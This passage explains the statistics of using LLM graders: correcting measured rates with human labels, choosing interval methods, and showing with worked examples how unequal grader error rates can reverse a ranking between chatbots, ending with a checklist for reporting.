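A confidence interval for a corrected rate has to account for uncertainty from two sources: which conversations the grader scored and which ones people labelled. The second usually matters more because human labels are scarce. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. Their example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero, and the interval can't extend below that. With the same error rates and 200 labels split equally between the two categories, a corrected rate of 50% would have an interval about 18 points wide.

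*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a free tool that applies PPI to common statistical tests. The tool requires at least 15 human labels, on items chosen at random, before it reports a result. As a rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if the square of its correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, at which point each human label counts as about 1.5 labels. Below 0.2, the grader is too poor to use. The grader in the support-bot example has a squared correlation of 0.31, which is between the two thresholds.

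Arawjo also simulated what happens when researchers run significance tests on a grader's uncorrected scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. This is probably because a small bias is more likely to look statistically significant when the scores are less noisy. For yes/no labels, a higher κ reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

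Arawjo advises against using the popular bootstrap on fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and most versions gave intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval did better for a simple rate. If teachers find leaks in 5 of 50 conversations, the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

Conversations from the same user aren't independent, so treating them as separate evidence also makes an interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent either. A chatbot developer could resample by user, keeping each user's conversations together.

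### How a bias can reverse a ranking

If a grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for two chatbots, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. The measured gap is therefore too small, but the grader still ranks the chatbots in the right order. This no longer holds when the grader's error rates differ between the chatbots.

Suppose tutor A leaks answers openly ("x is 5"), while tutor B hides them in questions ("Isn't 15 divided by 3 equal to 5?"). The grader catches nearly all of A's leaks but only half of B's:

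| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| True leakage rate | 10% | 15% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 95% | 50% |
| Grader's specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Reported rate | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Corrected with each tutor's own error rates | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The grader ranks the worse tutor first, and using A's error rates to correct both scores widens the false gap. Only separate labels for each tutor reveal the problem. Style bias could have a similar effect if a new prompt changes a chatbot's formatting, and so could self-preference if two chatbots run on different models.

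Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which an LLM grader reversed the ranking of two real models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but grading by Mistral Large showed Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points, and the confidence interval for Gemma's lead was entirely below zero. Another correction, PPI++, used separate labels for each model and correctly showed Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

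This is an extreme case because the grader was poor. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen. The grader was much better on maths questions, where the two models were almost exactly equal, but the raw scores still showed a significant lead of 4.6 points for Qwen. Developers often compare two versions of a chatbot that are about as evenly matched as this.

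### What a trustworthy report contains

A team that reports frustration in its support bot could write: "The grader flagged 25% of 10,000 conversations from the first week of November. After correction with human labels for a random 400, we estimate that 10.6% were frustrated (95% interval 8% to 13%)." To let readers judge that estimate, the report should also include:

- the rubric, the grader's prompt and the exact model version
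- how the team chose the labelled conversations, how many people labelled each one, and how well a held-out person agreed with the others
- sensitivity and specificity, with their intervals, and separately for each chatbot in a comparison
- the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers
- the results of any tests for bias, such as padding replies or changing their format

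Fiedler recommends most of the statistical items on this list. When a grader's sensitivity and specificity are poor, or differ clearly between two chatbots, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result. For example, Khan Academy can safely say that its grader labelled 0.7% of conversations constructive, but not how many were constructive.
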